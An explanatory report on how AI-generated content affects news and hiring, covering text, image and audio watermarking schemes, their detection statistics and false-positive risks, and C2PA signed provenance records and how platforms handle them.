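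Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are confident that AI makes false news relatively cheaper. They are less sure how it affects readers' ability to recognise false news, since AI can help people both disguise and detect it. They presume that the overall effect is harmful, at least for now, because people do not check everything they read.

AI can also reduce the supply of true news even if no false news exists. If people get their answers from a chatbot instead of visiting the newspaper that did the reporting, the newspaper earns less and produces less. Readers may benefit at first, since the chatbot helps them find and use more of what is already known. But as that information goes out of date and publishers replace less of it, readers may end up worse off than before.

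The model's worst case is an "information collapse". In the model, news is harder to produce when there is little existing information to build on. If the stock falls too low, publishers cannot replace what goes out of date, and the stock shrinks to nothing. With the values from the graphs, collapse becomes unavoidable in a world without false news once intermediaries take about half of all reading time. Cheap false news can also cause collapse. If it costs 20% as much as true news and 60% of readers are discerning, true news eventually disappears even when intermediaries take a fifth of reading time. The values in the graphs are illustrative and were not estimated from data on real publishers.

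The model also leaves out several things that could protect reliable news. In it, publishers have no reputations to lose, readers do not pay for subscriptions, and AI companies do not pay for the reporting they use. In the version that produces most of the results, undiscerning readers never become suspicious, however much false news there is. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge that including reputation could be important and cite the German newspaper experiment as evidence.

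### A newspaper's readers after a warning about fakes

The picture quiz was part of that experiment, in which Campante and colleagues tested what readers would do after discovering that they could not recognise AI images. They randomly divided 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, into two groups. One group took the AI quiz, and the other had the much easier task of naming the countries shown in similar photographs. For about 6,000 participants, the researchers could also see how often they visited the newspaper's website and whether they cancelled their subscriptions.

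The AI quiz increased readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also reduced their trust in every news source they were asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Overall, trust fell slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations (0.1 in an earlier version of the paper).

These readers nevertheless used the newspaper more. Their daily visits rose by 2.5% compared with the other group in the first three days, and by about 1.5% over two weeks. After five months, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher than in the other group, which meant about a third fewer cancellations. The researchers estimate that this would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

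Their explanation is that readers choose between sources by comparing them. If AI makes all news less reliable, but a good newspaper catches fakes better than other sources do, the newspaper's advantage grows even though people trust it less. The trust scores support this. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by only 0.02 from about 2.9, while trust in X, formerly Twitter, fell by 0.03 from about 0.25, a much larger proportion.

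This experiment is good evidence against the idea that suspicion must hurt reliable and unreliable publishers equally, but it comes from people who already trusted the newspaper. Only about 1,000 participants were not subscribers, so it provides little evidence on whether readers would subscribe for the first time, or whether an honest but unknown website would benefit. Readers who took the AI quiz also did not say they would pay more for news. One of the researchers works for the newspaper, but bias is less likely because participants were randomly assigned and the experiment measured actual cancellations.

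The effect of a single quiz may also be temporary. A follow-up survey in February 2026, using a different sample, found no difference in concern between the two groups. Repeated experience with fakes might have a more lasting effect, but it could hurt the newspaper if some fakes got past its editors.

### The liar's dividend

A publisher that remains reliable can still fail to convince people, especially if the person it exposes claims the evidence is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit to that person the "liar's dividend".

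In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real incident in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, the politician then either did not respond or falsely claimed that the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

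In response to written reports, both claims raised support for the politician, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

In three of four tests, calling a genuine video a deepfake produced no measurable gain in support. The exception came in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers could not tell whether this was because more people had heard of deepfakes by then or because the experiment took place just after an election, when party loyalty may have been stronger.

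It is also unclear how much of the benefit depended on fake media. Calling the story fake worked better than apologising, but not significantly better than simply denying it, and politicians denied true stories long before AI. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may also have become more believable now that people know about fakes, but their experiments could not test this.

Trust in the media was no lower after a false claim than after silence, but it was lower than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. The evidence is less certain on whether the claims made people doubt the story. In the last experiment, which used a clearer question, belief that the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. The earlier experiments that included a silent politician for comparison found no significant change.

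These experiments took place before most people had used an AI image or video generator. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, repeated the test with video in early 2024 and found a large effect. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. They asked participants to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants who then read that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read an apology.

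The comparison with an apology makes this hard to interpret, because an apology admits the fault. Participants who read the deepfake claim were more likely to think the video had been manipulated, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. Much of the rest may be because confessing to being drunk at work damages a politician's reputation. The participants also knew little about these politicians, whereas many Americans in the earlier experiments had already heard about the incidents. The study suggests that a deepfake claim can make people doubt a real video, but not that making the claim would leave a politician better off than saying nothing.

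### Which mechanism fits which channel

Cover letters fit Spence's account of a signal that has become too easy to produce. Galdin and Silbert's simulation also partly resembles Akerlof's market for lemons. When more able workers cannot prove their ability, employers will not pay them more, and those who need higher pay lose jobs to cheaper competitors. Workers with a reputation on Freelancer.com are less affected.

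News that depends on advertising fits Gresham's law more closely, because publishers earn the same from a visit whether the story is true or false. A newspaper can respond by putting its reporting behind a paywall, much as people kept their good shillings at home. Subscribers can still read it, but everyone else has fewer reliable stories to read. The comparison is imperfect because no law makes advertisers pay the same rate for every visit, and they could pay more for visits to publishers that check their stories.

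Subscriptions to unknown publishers fit adverse selection better, because readers cannot tell whether a new website checks its facts. An established newspaper is at less risk, and the German experiment suggests that it may even gain readers when people become more suspicious. Synthetic content could therefore strengthen the best-known reliable publishers and make it harder for new ones to start.

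Security reports do not fit any of the three mechanisms very well. The company can identify good reports and pays only for those, so it is not treating good and bad alike. But bad reports use up the time it needs to find the good ones.

Video evidence is another signal that persuades people because they think it is hard to fake. That may be why, in 2021 and 2022, falsely dismissing evidence as fake worked against written reports, which had always been easy to invent, but mostly failed against video. As people learn how easily AI can produce a convincing video, a politician may find it easier to dismiss a real one, even if nobody has ever made a fake video of that politician.

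## Watermarks that mark synthetic content

Employers on Freelancer.com could not see which proposals a machine had written, and programs that guess from a text's style make many mistakes. Watermarks, hidden patterns that AI companies can put in content as they generate it, offer another way to check. By December 2026 several large AI companies were marking images and audio, and some had begun marking text because European law now requires it. The public can check images and audio for these marks, but only selected organisations can check text.

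### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a random number normally determines which one it writes. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" and most readers would not care which.

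The watermark replaces the random number ordinarily used to choose each word with one calculated from a secret key and the previous few words. Anyone with the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether the words in a passage fit it. The pattern is in the choice of words, not in hidden characters, so it remains when someone copies and pastes the text. It carries no information about the user.

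*Keyrings and TextOrca* (Mistral, 2026) explains watermarking with coin tosses. Suppose someone uses a secret formula instead of a real coin to produce a sequence of heads and tails. The sequence looks fair to everyone else, but anyone who knows the formula can reproduce it. Twelve real tosses have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching it. A word of text usually provides weaker evidence than a coin toss, because a language model strongly prefers some words to others and often has no real choice.

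### The green list test

In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the version that is easiest to follow. Before the model chooses each word, a program uses the key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It slightly raises the probability of the green words, and the model then chooses as usual. The same word may be green after one phrase and red after another, so a reader can't find the watermark by looking for words that appear unusually often.

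The detector uses the key to rebuild the list for each position in the text, and counts how many words are green. It then calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where g is the number of green words, T is the number of words it checked, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The top of the fraction is the number of green words beyond what chance would produce on average. The bottom is the standard deviation, a measure of how far chance usually moves the count.

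Suppose a passage has 200 words and half the vocabulary is green. An unmarked passage should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, z is 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high.

For the same proportion of green words, a longer passage gives stronger evidence of a watermark. If 26 words out of 40 are green, z is only 1.9, and about 4% of unmarked passages would have at least as many green words. With 520 green words out of 800, z is 8.5. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) shows a paragraph in which 7 of the 8 words that could have been different match the key, compared with 4 of 8 in ordinary text. The difference could still be due to chance, because if each word has an even chance of matching, ordinary text would match at least 7 times out of 8 in about 3.5% of cases.

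Someone also has to set the threshold, the number of green words at which the detector reports a watermark. Suppose marked passages of 200 words contain 130 green words on average. A threshold of 117 would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages and miss about 2% of marked ones. Raising it to 122 would cut false alarms to about 0.1% but miss about 10% of marked passages. Raising it to 130 would nearly eliminate false alarms but miss nearly half of the marked passages.

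These calculations assume that each word is a separate piece of evidence. A song with a refrain breaks that assumption, because the same accidental matches recur each time the refrain repeats. A well-designed detector therefore counts a repeated phrase only once.

The green list's main disadvantage is that it makes the model use green words more often than it otherwise would, and a strong enough bias toward them could make it choose a worse word.

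### Changing only the source of randomness

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a scheme in 2022 that avoids this distortion. The key and the preceding words give every candidate word a number r between 0 and 1. The model chooses the word with the highest value of

r^(1/p)

where p is the probability that the model gave the word. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. The formula gives 0.32 for "overcast" and 0.41 for "grey", so the model writes "grey". After a different phrase the numbers would be different, and over many phrases "overcast" would win 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

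The detector calculates r for each word in a passage. The average is 0.5 in ordinary text but higher in marked text, because the generator tends to choose words with a high r. The average r for a chosen word with probability p is 1 ÷ (1 + p), which is 0.67 for a word that had an even chance but barely more than 0.5 for one that was almost certain. Predictable words therefore give very little evidence of a watermark.

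SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, similarly leaves the probabilities alone but chooses each word through a kind of tournament. In a simplified version, the model draws two candidates for the next word using its ordinary probabilities. The key gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. "Overcast" still wins 60% of the time on average, because both draws produce it in 36% of cases and it wins half of the 48% in which the draws differ. But the winning word has a score of 1 about 62% of the time instead of 50%, a difference the detector can measure. The real system runs many rounds for each word.

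Google tested SynthID-Text by giving some users of its Gemini chatbot watermarked answers and comparing how often each group rated answers thumbs up or thumbs down. The *Nature* paper covered nearly 20 million responses, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. This is good evidence that the watermark does not make individual answers worse, but it tells us less about whether different users still get different answers, since people rated only the answers they were shown.

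A known weakness of Aaronson's scheme is its lack of variety. The key and the preceding words determine the next word, so people who send the same prompt may get the same reply. OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, is designed to limit this problem. Its lead author, Xiang Li, gave Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026) a simplified example in an interview for the Chinese newspaper article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half reduce it to 30%. The average across all keys is still 50%, and the model can write either word with any key. A setting controls how much the watermark may restrict the model's choice of words.

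The extra freedom leaves less evidence for the detector. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) proves that textGrain becomes undetectable in some predictable texts where Aaronson's mark could still be found. The paper also constructs a simple scheme that keeps the same amount of randomness and stays detectable in a case where textGrain is not, so better designs may avoid some of the loss in detectability.

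Mistral's own answer, published on 2 December, is to keep many sets of keys and choose one at random for each request. With a target of one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked texts, Mistral detected 91% to 95% of marked responses of 256 tokens. It reports that this was better than SynthID-Text and textGrain, with a similar loss of variety. OpenAI had earlier reported that textGrain matched or beat the methods it tested, including SynthID-Text. Each company's comparison favored its own method, so an independent test would be more useful than either.

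### Images and audio

An image has much more room for a watermark than a paragraph does, because a photograph has millions of pixels and a program can change their colours slightly without anybody noticing. Google's SynthID for images uses two neural networks trained together, one to add a faint pattern across the picture and the other to find it. Because the pattern is spread widely, some of it often survives cropping or a screenshot. Audio watermarks change the sound in ways too small for people to hear.

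OpenAI warns that compression, cropping and noise can weaken these marks, and that its checker may miss a mark in a very short or heavily altered audio clip. OpenAI therefore also attaches a signed record to its images. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that such a record can hold more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

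An AI watermark has to work on pictures nobody has seen before, while the hidden pattern on banknotes appears on a small number of known designs. Google had already watermarked more than 20 billion items when it published *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*.

### False positives and wrong accusations

Watermark detectors can lead to wrong accusations for the same reason as the program that flagged honest job applicants. Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when most documents checked are unmarked.

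*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for textGrain. With a false-positive target of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Suppose a university checks 10,000 short answers, 100 of which carry the mark. The detector would find about 80 of those. At the target rate, it would also flag 99 of the 9,900 unmarked answers, so more than half of the answers it flagged would be false positives.

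In general, the share of flagged documents that are unmarked is

f(1 − s) ÷ [f(1 − s) + ds]

where f is the false-positive rate, d is the share of marked documents that the detector finds, and s is the share of all documents that are marked. The table compares the textGrain figures with a stricter detector like Mistral's, which finds about 93% of marked texts with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Share of documents that are marked | Flags that are wrong (80% found, 1% false positives) | Flags that are wrong (93% found, 0.1% false positives) |
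|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 55% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 52% |

The reliability of a flag depends on the share of text that carries the particular mark the detector looks for, not on the share written by AI. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, but only 250 of those came from the company whose detector the university uses. The detector flags 200 of those 250, along with about 90 answers that students wrote themselves and seven or eight that came from other companies' models. Students therefore wrote roughly 30% of the flagged answers, compared with 10% if all the AI answers had carried the same mark.

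Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. At a 1% false-positive rate, a student who hands in ten honest essays has almost a 10% chance of having at least one flagged, if false alarms are independent.

A watermark test is much safer when there is already good reason to suspect AI use. If a teacher has other evidence that makes AI use as likely as not, the first row of the table applies, and a flag would be wrong only about 1% of the time. Screening everyone with the same test would produce far more wrong accusations for each right one.

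### What the companies mark and who can check

Anthropic announced its text watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, in August 2026. The company applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit marking to Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models covered, which include all the newest ones and several released before the European rules took effect. The mark also appears in text that customers generate through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

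OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. In October it extended watermarking to text, using textGrain instead. According to Rijo, OpenAI planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex, by default in the European Union over the following weeks. Business customers anywhere who build OpenAI's technology into their own products can turn on the text watermark for some models. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

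Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every. On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone, after limiting it to selected testers for more than a year. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that people can upload a photo, video or audio file. The site detects SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple's to follow.

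| Company | Who can check text | Who can check images and audio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and some business customers | Anyone can check a file for a signed record from Claude |
| OpenAI | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves | Anyone |
| Google | Text is not among the formats listed for the public site | Anyone, including for video |

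Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most people cannot test for Claude's watermark. Anthropic lets some businesses use its detector, but only to check their own Claude output. An employer who wants to check applicants' cover letters does not seem to qualify, although AI has clearly made those letters a less useful signal.

OpenAI says it keeps the text detector off the public web because the detector could miss marks or raise false alarms. This concern is sensible, since people could easily misread a result. Unlimited access to any detector would also help people who want to defeat it. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for software developers, strictly limits how often customers can check images and audio, and forbids them to use repeated checks to work out how to evade a watermark.

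A shopkeeper without the central bank's sorting machine can still look at a banknote's hologram, but a reader of watermarked text has no equivalent check and has to rely on an organisation with access to the detector.

### Short, factual and rewritten text

A watermark needs places where the model could reasonably have chosen another word. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's most famous work, the *Principia*. The word after "Principia" has to be "Mathematica", so that word can't carry a watermark. The same is true of the answer to 2 + 2 and of much computer code, though comments in the code leave more choice. OpenAI says its detection rates were "substantially lower" for text of this kind, such as mathematics.

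In psychology text, where the wording is freer, OpenAI's detector found about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words) and 80% of passages half that long. Many messages people might want to check, such as product reviews and complaints to shops, are much shorter.

Editing also weakens the evidence, because new words match the key only by chance. Fan reports that in OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% after they replaced 25%. In the green list example, if rewriting removed half of the surplus green words, the count would fall from 130 to 115 and z from 4.2 to 2.1. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't completely remove its own watermark, which uses a different method, but it gives no detection rates to compare with OpenAI's.

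A longer text makes a watermark easier to detect only if enough marked words survive. The evidence grows with the number of surviving marked words, while random variation grows with the square root of the text's length. If 100 marked words survive in a text of 10,000, the evidence is about as large as the random variation. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that if the number of surviving marked words grows more slowly than this square root, no test can reliably detect the textGrain watermark, however long the text. Other theorists have shown, under fairly general assumptions, that no watermark can survive every determined adversary.

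### Separate keys and open models

Anthropic's detector can detect only watermarks made with Anthropic's key, so it can't identify text from ChatGPT or Gemini, even if that text has its own watermark. A newspaper that wanted to check a reader's letter thoroughly would need access to several companies' detectors, and each extra test would add to the risk of a false alarm. If five independent detectors each had a false-positive rate of 1%, nearly 5% of letters written by people would be flagged by at least one.

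Images are in a better position than text because several companies mark them with SynthID, and Google's public site can read all of those marks. Text has no such shared system yet, and companies are still choosing different methods. Google's *SynthID Detector* explains that Google has released the SynthID-Text software for other developers to use. Having the software does not give anyone the keys that other companies use.

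Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to watermark. The text watermarks described here operate as the model generates each word and are not part of the model itself. A company that publishes a model can recommend a watermark and supply the software, but it cannot make sure that everyone who runs the model uses it. Mistral, for example, publishes many of its models and can mark the text its own service produces. As a result, watermarks mostly identify text from people who use the big companies' services and have little reason to hide that they do.

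### Writing, editing and translation

A text watermark shows that a model probably chose many of the words, but not who had the ideas or did the research. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) gives the example of a press release that could carry an AI mark even though a person drafted it and Claude only tidied it up or translated it.

How much of a watermark the press release carries depends on what Claude does to it. If Claude corrects only the spelling and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and there may be too few changes for a detector to find the watermark. If Claude translates the press release, it chooses every word, so the result carries a full watermark. A detector therefore couldn't distinguish an article that a Polish scientist wrote in her own language and had Claude translate from one that Claude invented at somebody's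 request. Somebody who takes all their arguments from a chatbot but writes them up in their own words would leave no watermark.

Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Li told Fan that a watermark is a clue for further investigation and can't show how much of a text a human wrote. Pictures present the same problem, since Google's detector looks for signs that AI created or edited a file. A flagged photograph of a flood may be entirely AI-generated, or it may be a real photograph in which somebody used AI to brighten the sky.

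This limits what an institution can fairly do with a positive result. A university that bans all AI use could treat a long marked passage as strong evidence that a student broke the rule. A university that allows AI for translation or language correction could not, because permitted and forbidden uses would leave the same mark.

### False attribution

A watermark can also connect a company or a writer with content they did not produce. If outsiders could imitate a company's mark, they could make its model appear responsible for a threat or a libel. They could also make a genuine document look synthetic, which would give a politician who wanted to dismiss it apparent evidence that it was fake.

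A watermark can mislead readers about who wrote a text even if nobody forged it. Anthropic warns that people may change marked text or combine it with other material after Claude has processed it. Suppose a campaigner asks Claude for a balanced summary of a new tax, then adds two false sentences. The detector may still find the watermark in Claude's text and correctly report that Claude was probably involved. A reader could easily conclude that Claude wrote the false sentences too, because the watermark does not record what the original summary said.

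## Signed records that vouch for a file's origin

Unlike a watermark, a signed record has room to describe where a file came from, what people did to it and which tools they used. It also works for genuine photographs, which have no AI watermark. The main standard for these records is Content Credentials, which C2PA maintains.

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, crops it on a laptop and sends it to a newspaper, which publishes it and posts it on LinkedIn. Each step affects the picture's signed record differently.

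### In the camera

The photographer uses a Canon EOS R5 Mark II, one of two models that work with the signing system Canon (2026) launched for news organisations in May. The camera records the date, time, location, equipment and settings. Canon warns that the time may be wrong because it comes from the camera's internal clock.

The camera then calculates a hash, a short number computed from the contents of a file of any size. With SHA-256, a common method, the number has 256 binary digits, which allows about 10^77 values. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another picture with the same hash. The camera also hashes each of its statements, puts all the hashes in a list and signs the list. Anyone can alter the picture or the statements, but their hashes will then no longer match the signed list, much as clipping a milled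 coin spoiled the marking on its edge.

The camera signs the list with a private key, a secret number stored inside the camera. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate attached to the record names the holder of the keys. An organisation called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking who or what the holder is.

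Certificates expire, which would eventually make old photographs impossible to verify. Canon's system therefore adds a time-stamp from an outside service, which receives a hash and returns a signed note of the time. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, compares this service to a notary. The time-stamp shows that the picture and its record existed by then, while the certificate was still valid, but not when the picture was taken. A photographer with no internet connection can add the time-stamp later, as long as the certificate has not yet expired (C2PA, 2025).

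### In the editing program

The photographer crops and brightens the picture in Adobe Photoshop, which supports the standard. These changes give the picture a new hash, so the camera's record no longer matches it. Photoshop makes a new record containing the new hash and a list of the edits, and signs it with its own key. If the photographer had used an AI tool to remove a lamp post, the record could label that edit as AI-made.

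Photoshop also copies the camera's record into the new record as an "ingredient". A collage has several ingredients, each with its own history, and C2PA compares the result to a family tree. The edited picture usually comes without the original, so a reader can't recalculate the original's hash and check the camera's record again. Photoshop makes that check when it adds the ingredient and stores the result, so the reader has to trust Photoshop for this step.

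The history can also have gaps. If the photographer had cropped the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the history would omit the crop. C2PA holds that the next signer implicitly vouches for the missing step. That signer may not know about it, so the assurance depends on how carefully the signer checks files before signing.

### In the newsroom

Only cameras, programs and other tools can sign the main record. A newspaper that wants its name on the picture adds a second signature with its own certificate. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose (IPTC, 2026). It confirms that each organisation publishes news, but does not judge whether the news is good or true. A certificate costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars or euros a year, but most of the expense comes from connecting the signing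 tool to the newsroom's other systems.

A newspaper's website usually makes several copies of a picture for different screens. Each copy has a different hash, so the newspaper has to sign every one. The companies that deliver web pages may also strip the signed records from images unless the newspaper changes the settings.

Broadcasters have shown that the whole process can work. Kaptur describes a 2026 demonstration in which CBC/Radio-Canada and the European Broadcasting Union took video from a Sony camera that signs its recordings, edited it in Adobe Premiere Pro, signed it again for publication and showed it in a player that let viewers check the record.

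### On the social platform

When the newspaper posts the flood picture on LinkedIn, the site reads the record and puts a small "cr" pin in the corner. A reader who clicks the pin can see which tool made the record and who owns the certificate. But according to IPTC, LinkedIn strips the record from the copy it displays, so a reader who downloads the picture can't check it independently.

Someone can still recover the record if the newspaper stored a copy in an online database. A watermark in the picture can carry the copy's reference number. A program can also search the database for the picture's fingerprint, a number calculated from its visible features. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint stays nearly the same when someone shrinks or compresses the picture, so the program looks for a close match.

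A close match may be the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person review any record found through a fingerprint. The hash test will also fail, because LinkedIn has changed the file. IPTC suggests storing a small copy of the original picture with the record, which would let the reader compare it by eye with the altered one.

These methods also depend on somebody paying for the database. C2PA does not run a central one, and World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, based on research that ended in mid-2025, found few such databases. Adobe has published an open watermark that anyone can use, but IPTC warns that people can work out how to remove it. The watermark therefore protects records against accidental loss but not against someone who wants to hide a picture's history.

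### Which signers count

Anyone can create a pair of keys and a certificate with a famous company's name on it, so a checking program needs a rule for which certificates to accept. C2PA publishes a trust list of approved certificate authorities. The program looks up who issued the signer's certificate, then who approved that issuer, and continues until it reaches an authority on the list or finds that none of the issuers is on it. Web browsers use the same method to check that a site belongs to the address it claims.

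C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three results a reader may see. "Valid" means nobody has altered the file or the record since signing, but the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means the signer is also on the list. "No Content Credentials found" means the file never had a record or has lost it. A "valid" result alone is weak evidence of origin, since an impostor could sign a fake with a home-made certificate and get the same result.

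Companies now have to show that their products follow the standard and protect their signing keys before they can get certificates under the official list. C2PA opened this conformance programme in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. C2PA froze its earlier, temporary list on 1 January 2026, but it still accepts, under its older rules, pictures that were signed while their certificates from that list were valid.

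No single organisation issues all the records the way a mint issues coins, but C2PA decides who may vouch for the signers. Its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, and C2PA's *News* page reports that TikTok joined in July 2026. Some of these members make the AI systems and run the platforms that the records are supposed to make more transparent, so the committee has a clear interest in how strict the rules are.

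### What a valid record proves

If the signer's key is secure, a valid record from a trusted signer proves that the named signer made the statements it contains about a file, and that nobody has changed the file or the statements since. It does not prove that the statements are true, or that a picture shows what its caption claims.

Suppose someone displays an AI-generated picture of a flood on a good monitor and photographs the screen with a signing camera. The record correctly gives the camera, the settings and the place. It may also describe the picture as a digital capture from real life, which is literally true because the camera photographed a real screen. The goldsmith's servant who swore that he had put no coins in the pot used a similar trick. The World Privacy Forum reports that one camera maker includes depth measurements in its records. These could reveal a flat screen, but only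 if somebody checks them, and a genuine photograph of a poster would look just as flat.

A staged scene is even harder to catch. A customer who lets healthy crabs die and then photographs them with a new phone could produce a perfect record. The depth measurement would show real crabs, and the time and place could match the delivery. The seller would have good evidence that somebody photographed dead crabs, but no evidence of why they died.

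Publishers can also sign misleading material by mistake. World Privacy Forum describes a media company that attached Content Credentials to a video it had verified. The company later issued a correction because a social media user had edited older, unrelated footage into the video. The signature still correctly identified who had vouched for the video, so viewers knew whom to hold responsible.

Records are more useful against old pictures presented as new. If a flood photograph has a reliable time-stamp from 2024, it can't show a flood in 2026. But a time-stamp can't prove that a picture is recent, because someone can sign an old picture today and get a new time-stamp.

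### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Nikon added signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025 and suspended the service the following month. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw that let the camera sign pictures it had not taken, and used it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon withdrew every certificate it had issued for the service and told customers that the pictures they had signed no longer counted as proof of origin.

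The failure occurred when Nikon issued trusted certificates to cameras that could not reliably distinguish their own photographs from other files. The hashes and signatures had worked correctly, just as genuine Mint dies would still leave a correct impression on base metal.

Withdrawing the certificates did not fully solve the problem, because the available checking tools did not look for withdrawn certificates by default and still accepted the false pictures. When Horshack turned that check on, the pictures failed. Honest photographers also lost the proof for their own work, because Nikon had no simple way to separate their pictures from the false ones.

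### How many devices and files carry records

IPTC lists cameras from Canon, Leica, Nikon and Sony that can sign files, although the Leica and Nikon models use older versions of the standard. Most are expensive professional models, and Canon charges extra to activate the feature. Google brought signing to ordinary users in 2025 with the Pixel 10 phone, whose camera app attaches a record to every JPEG photograph, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds records to pictures edited with AI, and OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft add them to content their AI systems generate.

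Totals for the whole industry are less reliable. C2PA (2026) reported in February that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" had live applications of Content Credentials. But the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* gives the same number for the size of its own community. The 6,000 are therefore probably supporters, many of whom may not sign anything. The 54 products that have passed C2PA's tests are a more reliable minimum.

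IPTC measures how often pictures on news sites reach readers with their records intact. Each month, its crawler collects the main photograph from up to 20 recent articles on each site. On 1 November 2026, IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) found Content Credentials on 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 publishers, or about 40 pictures, up from 0.22% in July.

Few of these records seem to come from cameras. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) identifies the signers of the 15 records it found in July. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four (all on its own website), Adobe three and the design company Canva two. Two records failed the check, one because the image had changed after signing and the other because its certificate had expired.

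Publishers may have signed more pictures than these figures suggest, because IPTC can't tell whether a picture never had a record or lost it on the way to the reader. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) reports that in September, 89% of the images had no embedded information, not even a photographer's name. A similar count in 2018 found 80%. News sites were therefore already removing information from photographs before Content Credentials existed, and signing more pictures won't help readers much until the sites stop removing it.

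The count also leaves out video. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts, and IPTC reports that a Japanese broadcaster said at an October 2026 meeting in Tokyo that it had been using the standard in its regular work for a year.

### What platforms keep and display

The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a Content Credentials record to eight large social platforms. According to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, all eight stripped the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to open.

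In a larger test in October 2025, the online publication Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, acknowledged that many platforms read the records but sometimes used them only internally.

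In 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The results also depended on the AI tool and on the device used to upload the file. Meta did not seem to attach records to images from its own AI site, even though it is on C2PA's steering committee.

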